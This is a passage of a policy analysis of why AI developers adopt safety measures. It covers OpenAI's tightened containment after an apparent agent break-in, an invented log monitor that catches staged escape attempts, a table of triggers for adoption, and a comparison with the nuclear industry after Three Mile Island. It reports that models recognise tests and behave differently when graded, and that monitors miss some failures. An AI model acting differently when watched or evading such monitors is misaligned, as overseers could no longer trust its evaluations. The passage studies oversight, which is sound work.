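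The company could adopt the document quickly, but much of the evidence for it was missing. A safety case for training has to show how a model will behave in situations nobody has tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, online by early December, explains why this is hard. Models can recognise a test, monitors miss some failures, and what staff see in their own work may not hold elsewhere. In one study, some models often reasoned about how they were being graded, and these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests therefore made them look worse than they were, but still ranked models usefully. OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for rare misbehaviour and plans to make their findings a core part of its safety cases once the method matures.

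Kingdon's account fits this fairly well. The structured written argument, which existed elsewhere, passed within weeks, and the unfinished part became a goal. But the potential delay could also explain this result. A rule against training any model without a convincing safety case might force OpenAI to stop training for months, and its leaders might reject that rule even if the method were perfect.

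### Engineering under pressure

OpenAI's new containment is better evidence for the rival explanation, because the company had to rebuild much of its research environment. Axios reported that in the first week of August, OpenAI's technical staff told the Black Hat security conference that the company was slowing its tests while it upgraded its security. Engineers reduced accounts' permanent access and moved safety and alignment research into the new environments first. By November, according to OpenAI, they had also put work inside virtual machines, which separate a program from the computer it runs on.

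OpenAI kept jobs stopped until they met its new requirements. Under such a rule, a safeguard that isn't ready prolongs the stoppage, but the company still has to adopt it. OpenAI also moved money and chips. Zvi quotes Sam Altman as saying it had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring.

Defenders of the preparation view can answer that by August, security engineers had already used isolation and virtual machines for decades, and that somebody at OpenAI may already have designed a safer research environment. The pause was also partly planned in advance, since Forlini notes that OpenAI's framework already called for one at the Critical level. That provision can't explain the July restrictions, however.

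Readiness and cost are hard to separate because preparation makes a measure cheaper. In the first section's rule, a tested prototype lowers C. Measures that were ready but still expensive help separate the two. OpenAI could have paused training at any time and extended its coding monitor before July, but it did both only after the break-in. In these cases the severity of the break-in determined whether OpenAI acted, and earlier work probably determined which monitor it extended. The new containment suggests that a severe enough event can also get a measure built that wasn't ready, if engineers already know how to build it. Nobody yet knows how to produce all the evidence a full safety case needs, so pressure alone couldn't produce it in two months.

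### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

American nuclear companies faced a similar problem after the accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979. Each utility had run its plants largely on its own, and the industry had no body that inspected them all. The utilities had already announced their plan for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) when a presidential commission called in October for the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. They founded INPO in December, just over eight months after the accident.

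Some of what INPO needed existed before the accident. The US Navy had run reactors since the 1950s with strict training and regular inspections, and many of INPO's early staff came from the Navy. Its first head, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear submarine. The utilities also had trade bodies that they could use to reach agreement and share costs. They did not have a tested way to evaluate civilian plants, so INPO's staff developed one and began evaluations in 1980. The Navy's experience shaped INPO, but the accident explains why competent executives who had managed for years without such an institute began to pay for one.

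INPO had no legal power to close a plant. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that INPO had influence because another accident at any plant could ruin the whole industry. INPO told chief executives their plants' ratings in front of their peers. The utilities' mutual insurer required INPO membership, so a company that left would have lost its coverage.

The federal regulator backed INPO's peer pressure, which was much stronger once the regulator had shown what could happen to a plant that ignored it. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO's repeated criticism had achieved too little by March 1987, when the regulator shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the utility's board, and the chairman and president left in 1988.

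According to Zvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a comparable body in September 2026, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If they set it up by the end of March 2027, they will have taken about eight months from OpenAI's admission, roughly as long as the utilities took. They already meet in the Frontier Model Forum, but they have nothing comparable to the Navy's decades of experience. No insurer is known to require membership, and American developers, unlike the utilities, have no regulator that can shut them down. The nuclear case suggests they could set up an organisation quickly, but it might have little power.

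### One monitoring tool and four triggers

Suppose a researcher has built a small monitor that reads agents' logs and flags attempts to reach a forbidden network. The figures are invented. In trials, the monitor caught 45 of 50 staged attempts. It adds 4% to the inference compute of the jobs it monitors, so if those jobs use a tenth of the company's inference compute, the overhead is 0.4% of the total. It reviews 5,000 sessions a day and raises a false alarm in 0.2% of them, or ten a day. If each takes 15 minutes to check, that is two and a half hours of someone's time every day.

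Ten worried insiders might find the computing power themselves, but they would still need other people's consent to stop a job. Anyone proposing a safety measure therefore needs an argument that suits the trigger.

| Trigger | Evidence | Cost figure | Owner | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public incident | A replay of the incident, and staged escapes by other routes | Computing power, staff hours and days of delay if switched on now | A security team with someone always on call | Executives responsible for research and security |
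| Alarming test result | Detection rate on the model that gave the result | Cost through that model's development and use | The team that writes the safeguards report | At OpenAI, the advisory group recommends and executives decide, with board oversight |
| Legal deadline | The duty the tool helps to meet, and records a regulator could check | Yearly cost beside the possible fine and cheaper ways to comply | A technical team, with the legally responsible company | Legal and security leaders, then executives |
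| A rival's adoption | The rival's results, repeated on the company's own models | Overhead compared with the rival's | The team that runs the agents | A research lead for a trial, executives for wider use |

Speed matters most after an incident, and replaying the incident will persuade executives because it shows when the alarm would have sounded. But the replay is also the easiest test to pass, since the proposer already knows what the agents did. Escapes by other routes test the alarm better. The proposer should also say who may stop a job and on what grounds, to avoid repeating the confusion among OpenAI's staff in September.

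A test result gives someone proposing a safety measure an official route, but the measure has to meet a harder standard. At the Critical level in OpenAI's framework, catching 90% of staged escapes may not be enough without strong isolation. A legal deadline leaves time to plan, though lawyers may prefer whatever is easiest to document. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel are among those who can propose changes to OpenAI's legal framework, so a researcher would need a sponsor from that group.

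Someone proposing monitoring at another developer could have cited OpenAI's March post as evidence that a rival had adopted it. The post's author wanted monitoring to become an industry norm and thought other companies were doing worse. The post gave a coverage figure and a response time that competitors could try to match. No competitor is known to have adopted monitoring because of the post.

### Records that could settle the dispute

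Dated internal proposals would be the most useful evidence, because they would show whether a design and cost estimate existed before the trigger. Software records could show when engineers wrote the first working version. Staff assignments would show how many people the company reassigned after the trigger. Deployment logs would show when each part began to run, which may be weeks before or after the announcement.

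If earlier preparation determines what a company adopts, it would adopt measures with working prototypes much more often than equally useful measures without them, even when the latter would cost no more to finish. If the severity of the incident and the cost of the measures determine the choice instead, the company would adopt whatever best addresses the danger at a cost it accepts, and the lack of a prototype would only add building time. A worse incident would then lead the company to adopt more measures that nobody had started building.

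Investigators would also need to know which proposals the company didn't adopt. A company with hundreds of researchers probably has an old memo resembling almost anything it later adopts, so finding one proves little. Suppose there were 40 proposals of similar cost and value before an incident, and ten had working prototypes. If the company adopted eight of those ten and three of the other 30, preparation would have made a large difference. If it adopted three of the ten and nine of the 30, the adoption rates would be the same, and prototypes would seem not to matter.

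Some of these records could come out in California's lawsuit if the court orders OpenAI to hand them over. OpenAI could also publish the dates itself, starting with when it first estimated the cost of monitoring for the hacking tests and when it began moving its training offline.
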